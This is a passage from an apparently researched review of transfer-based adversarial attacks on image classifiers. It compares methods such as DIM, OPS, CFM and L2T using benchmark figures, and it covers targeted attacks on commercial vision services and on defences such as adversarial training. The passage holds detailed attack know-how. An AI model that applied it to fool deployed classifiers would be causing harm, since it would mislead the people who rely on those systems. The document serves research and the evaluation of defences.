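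DIM, the resizing and padding attack that some papers call DI, was the first of these methods and still performs well. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) compared 30 transfer attacks and found that DIM, from 2019, beat some later attacks. According to *The Scissors Effect* (2026), however, resizing helps transfer when the surrogate is undefended but harms it when the surrogate is adversarially trained.

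Later methods change parts of the image separately. Block shuffling and rotation (BSR) cuts the image into blocks, then rearranges and rotates them. Networks rely on different parts of an object, and a perturbation that still works after the shuffling can't concentrate on the part the surrogate relies on most. L2T learns at each step which combination to apply from a set of transformations. Both methods succeed on more than 90% of images against the older convolutional networks. Against ViT, BSR succeeds on 54.3% and L2T on 63.2%, compared with 27.5% for DIM.

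### Features, surrogates and generators

The attacks described so far directly target the surrogate's final output. Feature-level attacks target an intermediate layer, where a network represents things such as edges, textures and parts of objects. These attacks should transfer better if different networks share more of these features than of the calculations that turn them into labels.

FIA, for example, first estimates how much each feature supports the true label. It masks random parts of the image many times, computes the gradient for each feature and averages the results into a weight wₖ. It then minimises

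sum over k of wₖ · Fₖ(x′)

where Fₖ is the strength of feature k in the altered image. This suppresses features that support the label and strengthens those that count against it. The idea is appealing, but FIA fools ViT on only 12.6% of images, less than momentum alone. BFA, a later attack that also tries to separate features peculiar to the surrogate from shared ones, reaches 52.7%. The choice of features evidently matters a great deal.

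Using several surrogates at once is the most obvious remedy, and one of the oldest. In the 2016 study that introduced it, Liu, Chen and colleagues averaged the models' probabilities and attacked the average. With weights wₖ that add up to 1 and models with probabilities pₖ, the attacker maximises

L( sum over k of wₖ · pₖ(x′), y )

Later versions average the scores or the losses instead. Wang and colleagues attacked four convolutional networks together and tested the images on four vision transformers. The success rate on ViT was 32.2%, compared with 14.5% for the momentum attack on ResNet-50 alone. On Swin, another transformer, the rates were 65.3% and 28.1%.

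Wang and colleagues' results hardly support their conclusion that adaptive weights do better than equal ones. AdaEA, which adjusts the weights, scores 32.1% on ViT, and CWA, which looks for a weakness common to all the surrogates, scores 23.9%. Tao and colleagues got a similar result against Inception-v4, where a plain ensemble with momentum reached 75.6% and AdaEA 72.4%. *TransferBench* (Brau and colleagues, 2025) found that existing ensemble attacks fail to generalise to scenarios harder than those their inventors tested.

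An attacker with only one surrogate can modify it. MBA fine-tunes the network once and samples many slightly different versions of its weights, which takes less compute than training a new ensemble. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images more closely, which should push an attacked image away from what its class normally looks like. DRA reaches 75.3% on ViT, the highest figure in the benchmark for a single-surrogate attack other than OPS.

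Attacks that train a generator differ in their training objectives. LTP trains its generator to make the surrogate's features for the altered image as different as possible from those for the original. Its success rate is at least 98.4% on all four convolutional networks in the benchmark, but only 53.5% on ViT.

The benchmark's figures for generator attacks may depend heavily on details of the experimental setup. It reports 38.3% on ViT for CDA, which it calls CDTP, whereas Zhao and colleagues had measured 82.1% at the same budget. Differences in the ViT model or in how the generator was trained could explain the gap, but 44 points is a reason for caution about both numbers.

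The table shows the benchmark's results for one or two attacks of each kind. It omits ensemble attacks, which use different surrogates. The last column gives the average over the seven undefended models other than ResNet-50.

| Approach | Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | I-FGSM | 36.5% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 19.6% |
| Momentum | MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 34.3% |
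| Averaged gradients | VMI-FGSM | 70.8% | 31.9% | 53.5% | 54.6% |
| Flat regions | PGN | 88.7% | 50.1% | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| Flat regions | MEF | 95.3% | 68.4% | 88.3% | 86.7% |
| Transformed images | DIM | 71.0% | 27.5% | 45.3% | 50.9% |
| Transformed images | L2T | 95.1% | 63.2% | 86.4% | 85.5% |
| Intermediate features | BFA | 94.1% | 52.7% | 82.3% | 80.7% |
| Modified surrogate | DRA | 96.8% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 88.2% |
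| Generator | LTP | 99.8% | 53.5% | 94.1% | 87.5% |
| Transformations and noise | OPS | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% | 96.5% |

### How OPS works

OPS combines several of these ideas and uses much more computation. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) motivate it by an analogy with training. A classifier that overfits its training images does better if it also trains on altered copies of them, so making altered copies of the surrogate might help an adversarial example that overfits the surrogate.

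The attacker can produce as many variants of the surrogate as they like without training anything. If f is the surrogate, then "resize the image, then apply f" is also a classifier, and it behaves slightly differently from f. The same is true of "add some noise, then apply f".

The operations include ordinary data augmentation, the brightness scaling from an earlier attack called SIM, and DIM's resizing and padding. OPS also combines these operations into chains of up to four. With 20 basic operations, for example, there would be 160,000 possible chains of four. Since longer chains distort the image more, the pool contains the same number of chains of each length.

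Each of the attack's ten steps then goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for the current image as it is.
2. Build a pool of random noise patterns in six sizes, from half the perturbation budget to three times the budget, and draw Nₑ of them.
3. For each noise pattern, build a fresh pool of operations and draw Nₚ of them.
4. For each pair, add the noise to the image, apply the operation, and compute the gradient of the surrogate's loss.
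5. Average all of these gradients together with the one for the unaltered image.
6. Put the average into MI-FGSM's momentum rule, move every pixel value by 1.6/255 in the resulting direction, and clip.

In symbols, the average is

ḡ = [ ∇L(f(x), y) + Σⱼ Σₖ ∇L(f(opⱼₖ(x + δⱼ)), y) ] / (Nₑ · Nₚ + 1)

where x is the current image, δⱼ is a noise pattern and opⱼₖ is an operation drawn for it. At a budget of 16/255, the noise can be as large as 48/255. The victim never sees it, because OPS uses the noisy copies only to choose a direction and then throws them away. The finished image stays within 16/255 of the original.

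With T steps, an image costs T · (Nₑ · Nₚ + 1) gradient evaluations. Guo and colleagues tested three main settings with ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, as the surrogate:

| Noise patterns × operations | Gradients per image | ResNet-101 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 260 | 88.8% | 58.7% | 82.1% |
| 10 × 10 | 1,010 | 94.8% | 71.2% | 89.9% |
| 30 × 30 | 9,010 | 97.1% | 76.3% | 93.6% |

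Increasing computation about fourfold adds 12.5 points on ViT, and a further ninefold increase adds only 5.1. Guo and colleagues find that results level off at around 20 noise patterns and 20 operations.

Guo and colleagues write that OPS beats all eight rival attacks even at the one of these settings that uses the fewest gradients. It does so on six of the seven unseen models, by 0.2 to 2.9 points, but on DenseNet-121 an older transformation attack, SIA, scores 99.3% and OPS 98.6%. The large leads appear only at 1,010 gradients or more, with the rivals still at the default settings from their own papers. At very low gradient counts, plain DIM does better than OPS. Guo and colleagues suggest that most of OPS's operations are less useful than DIM's resizing, which a small random sample often misses.

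So it isn't clear how much of OPS's advantage comes from a better idea and how much from heavier averaging. Guo and colleagues' theory doesn't settle this either. They define the distance between two classifiers as the difference between their average losses, and argue that the victim must be near the surrogate because both classify well. But classifiers that are near each other by this measure need not be similar. The distance is zero even between two classifiers that make the same number of equally bad mistakes on entirely different images.

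For an attacker who can afford the computation, of course, it hardly matters why the attack works.

### How good the best results are

With ResNet-50 as its surrogate, OPS fools ViT on 90.6% of images in the benchmark and the other six unseen undefended models on between 95.3% and 98.8%. White-box attacks on such models succeed nearly 100% of the time, so lacking full access lowers the attacker's success rate by less than a tenth. Wang and colleagues give each attack's detailed settings only in their published code, so the article doesn't include the number of gradients computed for these results.

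Tao and colleagues got similar results when they ran OPS from a ResNet-50, with success rates of 88.8% on ViT and between 93.8% and 98.2% on five other unseen models. Success rates can include images the victim would have mislabelled anyway, but AutoAttack's images fooled the same ViT only 3.0% of the time. Unless AutoAttack's perturbations corrected many existing mistakes, ViT's error rate on the clean images can't be much above 3%, and nearly all of OPS's 88.8% must come from the attack.

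Adversarial images made on one ordinary network therefore fool these classifiers nearly every time, without any queries to them. If "solved" means only that, the problem is solved or very nearly solved for these classifiers at this budget.

The other attacks in the literature do much worse. ANA, a 2025 attack that trains an extra network to direct the surrogate's attention to critical regions, averages 34.5% on the benchmark's seven unseen models, compared with 34.3% for Momentum, from 2018. FAUG, another 2025 attack, averages 50.1%, compared with 50.9% for DIM. Publication date is therefore a poor guide to an attack's strength, but this doesn't weaken the case much, since an attacker needs only one method that works.

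### Attacks published since OPS

If the problem is nearly solved on these victims, later attacks should have little left to gain, and mostly that is what one finds. Tao and colleagues improved OPS by changing how it steps. The sign rule moves every pixel value by the same amount, whether its gradient is large or tiny. Written as ordinary gradient ascent, the step for value i is

α · sign(mᵢ) = (α / |mᵢ|) · mᵢ

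where mᵢ is the momentum for that value. The effective step size, α / |mᵢ|, grows as the momentum shrinks, which is the opposite of what an optimiser normally wants near a maximum. Their method, MDCS, remembers the smallest value that 1 / |mᵢ| has taken so far and never lets the multiplier rise above it again.

This change improves OPS by 0.5 to 1.2 points on the six unseen models. These gains are close to the noise for 1,000 images, though all six are positive. The change doesn't always help, despite the claim that it does. When Tao and colleagues added it to MEF, success on ViT fell from 65.3% to 58.7%.

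*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches for the perturbation in an image generator's compressed representation instead of in the pixels. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, its success rate averages 89.9% over convolutional networks and transformers, compared with 83.4% for the next-best attack, the feature-level P2FA. In the benchmark, P2FA averages 79.6% on the seven unseen models and OPS averages 96.5%. The test sets differ, but a 6.5-point lead over P2FA does not show that Latent Transfer Attack would beat OPS.

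Other recent papers report much larger gains. In *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) vary the surrogate's weights and mix features of the original image into those of the altered one. They report a success rate 19.1 percentage points above the best earlier method. In the benchmark, OPS leaves at most 9.4 points to gain on any of the seven models, so they must have either used harder victims and settings or had a strongest rival that was weaker than OPS.

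Liu, Guo and Gao's BMAT attack, which came out in August 2026, learns a good starting perturbation. While it does so, the surrogate's weights change to resist the attack, which should force the perturbation to rely on less fragile weaknesses. Adding BMAT to existing attacks nearly always makes them more effective. But its best combination with variance tuning fools ViT on only 16.6% of images and Swin on 40.2%, and the comparisons don't include OPS.

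The tests can't be directly comparable, so those numbers may not mark a return to 2021 levels. Variance tuning alone scores 10.7% on ViT in their experiments and 31.9% in the benchmark, while DRA, the modified surrogate, scores 5.3% and 75.3%. Running DRA without momentum explains some of its gap, and a smaller budget or another version of the victim could account for more. Whatever the cause, an undefended ViT is not always an easy target, and a method's success in one set-up may be a poor guide to its success in another.

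### Newer classifiers and smaller budgets

None of the seven unseen models in the benchmark is newer than 2021, and VGG-16 dates from 2014. Guo et al. and Tao et al. used much the same models in their main tests of OPS. A high score on these models is therefore weak evidence about a classifier someone might deploy today.

A model's robustness depends on its training as well as its age. Wang and colleagues point out that the newer versions of ResNet in a widely used software library are more robust because they were trained with stronger data augmentation, and recommend that researchers use them. If better training makes the same design harder to attack, scores on models with older weights will overstate how well an attack works on a current one.

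The broadest test that includes newer designs, *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023), predates OPS. It combined many of the standard remedies, such as resizing, scaling and momentum, and measured the results on ten families of classifier. These included ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, and BEiT, a vision transformer. The best combination had an average success rate of 56.7%. Zheng and colleagues combined attacks in pairs and found somewhat higher rates. Their best pair, SIA with an ensemble, averaged 78.5% on a set of victim models that included a few adversarially trained ones. OPS would probably do better than either, because it far outperforms the same methods on older models, but nobody has tested this.

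The other gap is that the success rates for OPS on images all come from tests at a budget of 16/255. Tao and colleagues did vary the budget, with Inception-v3 as the victim, and found that success rises with it and is near saturation at 16/255. In a linear model, the shift in the victim's score is proportional to the budget, so a budget of 4/255 produces a quarter of the shift. Real networks aren't linear, but an attack that barely succeeds at 16/255 is unlikely to succeed at 4/255.

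Zhao and colleagues found with DIM and CDA that the effect of a smaller budget depends on both the attack and the victim model. Zheng and colleagues report that some attacks that target meaningful features, including FIA and DRA, generally need larger budgets to stay effective. OPS averages over far more variation than any of these attacks, which might make it less sensitive to a smaller budget. Testing it at 4/255 and 8/255 against ConvNeXt and other recent models would show whether it also succeeds outside its usual test conditions.

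## Targeted attacks: making an unseen classifier give a chosen label

The best untargeted attacks fool undefended classifiers more than 90% of the time, but the attacker can't choose which wrong label the classifier gives. Attacks that aim for a particular label succeed much less often. In the 2026 benchmark, the strongest targeted attack crafted on a ResNet-50 makes VGG-16 give the chosen label on 80.5% of images and the vision transformer ViT on 41.5%. It almost never works against most of the defended models.

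### Why one particular label is harder

Write sⱼ(x′) for the score that the victim gives to label j. The two goals are then:

untargeted: sⱼ(x′) > s_y(x′) for at least one label j other than the true label y

targeted: s_t(x′) > sⱼ(x′) for every label j other than the target t

An untargeted attack on ImageNet succeeds if any of the 999 wrong labels scores higher than the correct one, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the chosen label scores higher than all 999 others. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) describes an untargeted attack as a targeted attack on whichever wrong label is easiest to reach.

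Suppose a victim model gives a cat picture a score of 9 for "cat", 7 for "dog" and 1 for "truck". The attacker wants the label "truck" and uses a surrogate model to alter the picture, which changes the victim's scores to 4, 6 and 5. The truck score is now higher than the cat score, but the dog score is the highest, so the victim labels the picture "dog". This would count as a success for an untargeted attack, but the targeted attack has failed.

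So the two models must have the target label in the same region, as well as a similar boundary around the true label. In 2016, Liu and colleagues moved a photograph of an anemone fish step by step along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction, and recorded the label that each of five networks gave at every point. The region with the true label had much the same boundary in all five networks. Further out, the networks gave different labels, and even the three ResNets differed from one another. No network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 labels, so most targets never appeared. The test covered only one photograph and one pair of directions, but it helps explain why single-step attacks usually missed the target label even on the surrogate.

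### From one surrogate to several

Liu and colleagues also measured targeted transfer, choosing for each of their 100 images a target label far in meaning from the true one. The network used to make the adversarial images gave them the target label every time, but any other network did so at most 4% of the time. Counting the target anywhere in the other network's top five labels raised the best rate to only 10%, and larger perturbations didn't help. Untargeted images with perturbations of about the same size fooled the other networks in 61% to 95% of cases.

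They then attacked four networks together and tested the images on the fifth. The three ResNets now gave the target label for 38%, 43% and 46% of the images, VGG-16 for 24% and GoogLeNet for 11%. The ResNets were fooled most often, probably because the attack on each one used the other two.

These perturbations had an average change of about 30 on the scale of 0 to 255, nearly twice the maximum that a budget of 16/255 allows, so the results aren't comparable with later ones. At 16/255, a basic ensemble attack seems to be of little use against transformers. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, it makes ViT give the target label on none of the 1,000 images, and the other three transformers on less than 1%.

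Clarifai, a commercial system, gave a label close to the target for 18% of the 2016 images made on four networks and for 2% of those made on VGG-16 alone. Liu and colleagues judged closeness by eye. For a picture of a rose hip with the target "stupa", for example, Clarifai returned "Buddha" and "temple".

### A gradient that fades too early

Later work found that part of the difficulty came from the loss function. A targeted attack with cross-entropy minimises −log p_t, where p_t is the surrogate's probability for the target. The gradient with respect to the surrogate's scores is

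p_t − 1 for the target's score, and pⱼ for the score of any other label j

*S⁴ST* (2024) explains that all of these gradients shrink towards zero as the surrogate becomes confident in the target label. The target's gradient is −0.1 when its probability, p_t, is 90% and −0.0001 when p_t is 99.99%.

One likely reason gradient size matters, even though the sign rule ignores it, is momentum. *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) adds each new gradient to the running total without rescaling it. If the later gradients are a thousand times smaller than the first ones, the first ones still determine the signs, and the attack keeps pushing in its initial direction. MI-FGSM rescales every gradient, so it should be less affected.

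Measurements also suggest that cross-entropy attacks stall. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) tracked 50 adversarial images made on a ResNet-50. With cross-entropy, the target label's lead over other labels grew rapidly in the first few steps, but only the logit loss kept increasing it afterwards.

In 2021, Zhao, Liu and Larson proposed the logit loss, which is the negative of the target class's logit (its score before conversion into a probability). The gradient of this loss with respect to the logit is always −1, however confident the surrogate already is. The attack can therefore use hundreds of steps, and targeted attacks need far more steps than untargeted ones.

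*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) compared the two losses with everything else held equal, using a ResNet-50, 300 steps and a perturbation limit of 16/255. The logit loss raised targeted success from 9.6% to 40.0% on VGG-16 and from 40.5% to 77.9% on DenseNet-121. On ViT, it raised success only from 0.8% to 3.9%, so the fading gradient can't have been the main obstacle for that model.

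A weakness of the logit loss is that it does not penalise high scores for other labels, and *Logit Margin Matters* found that over many steps it also raises those scores considerably. An alternative is to keep cross-entropy but first divide all the scores by a constant, which makes the surrogate's predictions less confident. If there is only one other label and the target's score is 10 points higher, the ordinary gradient is about −0.00005. Dividing the scores by 5 makes it about −0.024, which is about 500 times larger. The best constant depends on the surrogate, and *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration and Truncated Feature Mixing* (2024) tries to avoid choosing one by normalising the scores.

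### Competing features and the places where a classifier looks

Clean feature mixup (CFM) makes the surrogate harder to fool by mixing features from other, unaltered images into its intermediate layers at random points in the attack. The perturbation then has to produce the target label even when features of other objects, such as a dog or a teapot, are present. This helps against a victim network that may detect such features in the image anyway. In tests by Zeng and colleagues with a ResNet-50 surrogate, CFM averaged a 60.9% success rate on four unseen networks, compared with 38.6% for the logit loss. Directly suppressing the surrogate's other high-scoring labels, which seems the more obvious remedy, reached only 40.9%.

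Zeng and colleagues' own attack starts from a different observation. Networks tend to focus on the same part of an image for the object that is really there, but on quite different parts for the target class. In one example, VGG-16 detected the planted "marmoset" in the lower part of a flower crown, while ResNet-50 focused on the bottom right corner for that class.

The Everywhere attack therefore tries to plant the target all over the image:

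1. Divide the image into 16 blocks and pick nine at random.
2. For each of the nine, make a copy of the image in which everything outside that block is a uniform average colour.
3. Run the targeted attack on these nine copies and the whole image together.
4. Repeat with a new choice of blocks at every step.

To check whether this solves the problem they had identified, Zeng and colleagues measured how much of a victim's attention region for the target label was also in the attention region of the surrogate, a VGG-16. The overlap rose from 38% to 65% with ResNet-50 as the victim, and from 25% to 50% with Inception-v3.

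With a ResNet-50 as the source model, adding the scheme to the logit loss raised average success from 38.6% to 49.7%, and adding it to CFM raised average success from 60.9% to 69.8%. Some of the gain may come from extra computation. Over 200 steps, the scheme processes 2,000 images while the plain logit attack processes 200, and Zeng and colleagues don't give the simpler attacks equal computation in their main comparison.

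The surrogate makes a bigger difference than either improvement. Combining CFM and Everywhere gives an average success rate of 69.8% from a ResNet-50, 61.4% from a DenseNet-121 and only about 26% from a VGG-16 or an Inception-v3. The sets of victim models differ slightly, but not enough to explain that gap. The choice of target matters less. Always targeting the image's least likely label lowered the ResNet-50 average from 69.8% to 59.1%.

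### Slightly robust surrogates

Springer and colleagues changed the surrogate rather than the attack. They used ResNet-50s adversarially trained against extremely small perturbations. Their best setting for attacks on convolutional networks was a total perturbation length of 0.1 (the square root of the sum of all squared changes). If pixel values run from 0 to 1, spreading that evenly over a 224 by 224 image changes each value by about 0.07 on a scale of 0 to 255. An ordinary white-box attack would still easily fool a network trained this way.

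However, it is a far better surrogate than an undefended network. The table shows targeted success with the logit loss at 16/255. CLIP is a transformer trained to match images with captions, without ImageNet's labels.

| Surrogate (ResNet-50) | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40.0% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Robust to length 0.1 | 78.8% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
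| Robust to length 1 | 62.4% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Springer and colleagues attribute this to the features that networks use. An ordinary network relies partly on fragile patterns that a tiny change to the image can add or remove, and these patterns differ between networks. A slightly robust network no longer relies on the most fragile patterns, and the features it keeps overlap with those of every network they tested. With too much robustness, the surrogate stops using some patterns that ordinary victims use, and success on convolutional networks falls again.

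Some images by Zeng and colleagues fit this account. They started from a plain grey image and used a slightly robust ResNet-50 to create a perturbation for the label "chickadee". When amplified for display, the perturbation clearly showed a bird, and the Everywhere scheme produced at least four smaller birds. A perturbation that contains a faint image of the target should transfer better than one that exploits a quirk of a single network.

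But the gains from different remedies overlap. With CFM and Everywhere both in use, Zeng and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 averaged 71.2%, only slightly more than the 69.8% for an ordinary ResNet-50 on the same four victims. The small difference may be partly due to their reported training limit of 0.01, a tenth of Springer and colleagues' best value.

They also used the robust network against Google Cloud Vision. Across 100 images, the target appeared among the service's labels 6% of the time with the logit loss, 26% with CFM, and 47% with CFM and Everywhere together. The test was lenient because the target could appear anywhere in the list and a label with a similar meaning also counted, but the attackers knew nothing about the model behind the service. When Liu and colleagues reached 18% on Clarifai, no comparable targeted result existed.

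### Generators for one label at a time

Generator attacks can also be targeted. TTP, from 2021, trains its generator so that the surrogate's output for an altered image resembles its output for real pictures of the target class. M3D, from 2023, trains the generator against two classifiers at once and penalises disagreement between them, since an image that depends on one classifier's peculiarities is unlikely to fool both.

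Each TTP generator works for one surrogate and one target label, so covering all of ImageNet's labels takes 1,000 generators per surrogate. Zeng and colleagues couldn't train that many, so they compared the methods on ten target labels. TTP averaged 59.8% on the four victims, and C-GSP, which uses one generator for all ten labels, averaged 47.3%. CFM with Everywhere reached 75.5% without training a generator. A generator may still suit an attacker who has many images and only one target label.

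### How the attacks compare

The table gives the benchmark's results for most of these methods. The average covers the seven undefended models other than ResNet-50. Visformer is a transformer that also has convolutional layers. The last three columns show results for defended models. "Smoothing" means randomised smoothing, and DiffPure purifies images with a diffusion model.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Visformer | ViT | Average of seven | Adversarially trained | Smoothing | DiffPure |
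|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit loss | 22.8% | 24.7% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| TTP | 71.8% | 47.8% | 8.0% | 36.6% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| CFM | 54.2% | 63.7% | 21.6% | 47.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Everywhere | 64.2% | 72.6% | 23.0% | 54.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| M3D | 89.2% | 76.4% | 32.5% | 61.9% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| L2T | 80.5% | 93.6% | 41.5% | 77.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.9% |
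| OPS | 19.7% | 34.3% | 13.0% | 23.7% | 45.2% | 36.3% | 39.1% |

L2T, from *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024), performs best on undefended models. Wang and colleagues included it only as a representative untargeted attack for comparison. They rank Everywhere first in their text, but in their results L2T beats it on all seven unseen models by 16 to 35 points (18.5 on ViT). They also conclude that attacks on intermediate features consistently outperform attacks on the final scores. That holds for CFM, but two other attacks they put in the intermediate-feature group, Po+Trip and FFT, have lower averages than the logit loss.

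L2T's success rate falls less than one might expect when the label is chosen in advance. Its average over the seven models is 77.6%, compared with 85.5% in the untargeted test. However, the targeted attack ran for 300 steps instead of ten, so the true drop is probably larger. On ViT the rate falls from 63.2% to 41.5%. That is less than half the rate possible with white-box access, which lets attackers get their chosen label from an undefended network nearly every time (L2T scores 100% on ResNet-50).

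The figures for the logit loss show how much such results depend on the set-up. For images made on a ResNet-50 and tested on VGG-16 at 16/255, the success rate is 22.8% in the benchmark, 40.0% in Springer and colleagues, and 61.9% in Zeng and colleagues. In the benchmark, the attack makes ResNet-50 itself give the target label on only 57.2% of images, so something limited the attack even on the model used to make the images.

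Zheng and colleagues named Bayesian Attack (MBA) the best targeted transfer method, but their collection of attacks ends in 2023, a year before L2T appeared. In the 2026 benchmark, MBA averages 53.1% on the same seven models.

### Where the figure of 95% comes from

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) report a much higher targeted success rate in *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples*, 95.13% from VGG-19 to DenseNet-121 with the usual budget of 16/255. Their attack, TTAA, trains a generator to match the target class in both the surrogate's output and its intermediate features.

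This is the best of 18 results on unseen models, and the average is about 76%. With the same VGG-19 as the source model, TTAA scores 67.58% on ResNet-152 and 31.68% on SqueezeNet. All the victim models are convolutional networks, so the tests don't include transformers such as ViT.

The attack also had only three labels to learn: great grey owl, goose and French bulldog. For each one, the generator could learn from 1,300 pictures of the target and 50,000 other ImageNet images. A short list of targets can make the task easier. When Zeng and colleagues switched from random targets to a fixed list of ten, CFM with Everywhere rose from 69.8% to 75.5% with the same surrogate and victims. The effect is modest, and these three labels could happen to be easier or harder than those ten.

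A subtler problem is that Wang, Yang and colleagues used the victim models to choose the layer that supplies the features. They trained generators with different layers and kept the layers whose generators did well on those models. A real attacker who sends the victim no queries couldn't do this.

Having the right kind of data matters most. In a second test, the attacker used paintings instead of ImageNet photographs while the victims stayed the same. The success rate from VGG-19 to DenseNet-121 fell from 95.13% to 39.12%, slightly below the older TTP's 42.54%. The 95% figure applies to an attacker with three goals, plenty of the victim's training data and a well-matched pair of networks.

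### Recent attacks and the pixel budget

The 2025 attack Everywhere keeps to the 16/255 limit. The benchmark tests three other targeted attacks from that year at the same limit, and they do much worse. AIM, which guides a generator with an example picture of the target, averages 28.7% on the seven unseen models, less than half of M3D's score. IDAA, which mixes parts of the image together, averages 11.3%. RFCoA, designed mainly for attacks on objects in the physical world, makes VGG-16 and Inception-v3 give the target label on more than 98% of images, but succeeds on only 0.7% with ViT.

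Some newer work drops the budget. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to rebuild the picture around its main subject and add a second object, the carrier, in the background. Without a carrier, the attack put the target among an unseen classifier's top five labels 2.17% of the time on average. A carrier that shared some of the target's visual traits, but was not the target, raised the average to between 3.00% and 7.23%, depending on the version of the attack. When the carrier showed the target itself, the average reached as much as 55.07%.

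The last figure needs careful interpretation, because a classifier that lists "zebra" for a picture with a zebra in the background hasn't made much of a mistake. To see how much the carrier mattered, Jiang and colleagues whitened it out in 1,130 images that their surrogate had given the target label. The label disappeared in 597 of them. People still saw the intended subject as the main content in 5,398 of 5,400 images, so the attack does preserve the subject. But it changes pixels by far more than a few levels, so a high score here is little evidence about adversarial examples in the narrower sense.

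### Chosen labels on defended classifiers

Targeted tests give a clearer picture of defended models than untargeted ones, because errors on unaltered images hardly affect the results. The benchmark's adversarially trained model probably mislabels many such images, but it would very rarely give one the exact label the attacker had picked.

Apart from OPS, no targeted attack in the benchmark succeeds more than 0.3% of the time on that model, 0.4% against randomised smoothing or 2.9% against DiffPure. The trained denoiser is the exception among the defences, since L2T still produces its chosen label on 86.8% of images, a higher rate than on VGG-16.

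The OPS row doesn't fit this pattern. If the row is correct, OPS gets its chosen label from the adversarially trained model more than twice as often as from the undefended VGG-16. Its scores on defended models look much more like those of an untargeted attack. GRA, an untargeted attack of middling strength, scores 49.7% on the adversarially trained model, 43.1% against smoothing and 41.3% against DiffPure. The row also contradicts Wang and colleagues' own conclusion that all the attacks in this group have limited effect on defences.

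The original description of OPS doesn't support these figures either. The algorithm that Guo and colleagues published raises the loss on the true label and uses no target label, so somebody had to adapt it for this test. The most likely explanation is that the benchmark counted any wrong label as a success on the defended models. Without a rerun, the row shouldn't count as evidence that a targeted attack can beat these defences.

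The near-zero rates of the other attacks don't prove that the defended models are safe from targeted transfer, because those attacks used an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Springer and colleagues attacked five networks that had been trained against perturbations of length 3. Changing every pixel value by 16/255 produces a perturbation of length about 24, well beyond what these networks had learned to resist. Images from an ordinary surrogate still failed to transfer, but targeted success rose substantially as the surrogate became more robust. Targeted examples that transfer to such models therefore do exist within this budget.

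Wang, Yang and colleagues report even better results on adversarially trained victims, with TTAA succeeding on 30.75% to 75.41% of images despite being trained on paintings. They don't state the perturbation budget used to train those victims. A network trained against very small perturbations could behave almost like an undefended one when attacked at 16/255, which would explain why the defence lowered TTAA's success rate by only about three percentage points.

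## Untargeted attacks on defended classifiers

Published success rates for attacks on defended classifiers vary widely. In one evaluation, the best transfer attack fools a strongly defended model on 1.14% of images. In another, OPS fools an adversarially trained model on 60.9% and one protected by purification on 88.9%. Much of the difference comes from the perturbation budget, the choice of attack and how the tests treat images that the model mislabels even without an attack. But the defences also work in quite different ways, and some do little to stop a good attack.

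### What adversarial training does to a transferred image

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on the training images. Adversarial training tries to make it small on the worst image that an attacker could produce from each of them:

minimise over θ the average, over training images x with labels y, of [ the maximum of L(f_θ(x′), y) over all x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i ]

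The inner maximum is the same problem the attacker tries to solve. Nobody can solve it exactly, so the trainer approximates it, usually with a few PGD steps, and then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss on the resulting image. TRADES, a widely used variant, keeps the ordinary loss on the unaltered image and adds a term for how far the worst x′ can move the model's prediction. The coefficient on that term controls how much accuracy the trainer gives up for robustness.

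The formula covers transfer attacks even though it contains no surrogate. The maximum is taken over every x′ within the budget, including transferred images, so a transferred image's loss cannot exceed it. If training has really made the maximum small for an image, no perturbation within the budget will fool the model on that image, whichever surrogate was used to make it. This protection holds only up to the ε used in training, and only for images on which the training succeeded.

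In the toy case with three pixel values, the inner maximum shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 4ε for the victim's weights (2, −1, −1). Training that penalizes this shift will shrink any weight that does little to separate cats from dogs. The transferred shift can never be larger than the white-box shift, so this training also lowers the upper limit on the transferred shift.

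### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A defender needs to know how often a worst-case attack succeeds, and a weak attack underestimates that rate. AutoAttack is the usual way to avoid this problem. It runs four attacks that need no manual tuning: two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, one that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square, which uses only the model's scores. An image counts as robust only if the model still labels it correctly after all four.

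RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, with a perturbation budget of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The best robust accuracy it lists for CIFAR-10 is 73.71%, from a model that trained on 300 million extra synthetic images and labels 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) set a record of 71.0% with a model of one billion parameters and a dataset of one billion images. That model still misclassifies 29% of images under AutoAttack, including those it would get wrong without an attack.

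The RobustBench leaderboard excludes models whose calculations involve randomness or an optimisation loop, unless the defence comes with a proof. RobustBench excludes them because such defences often make gradient-based attacks harder without improving robustness much.

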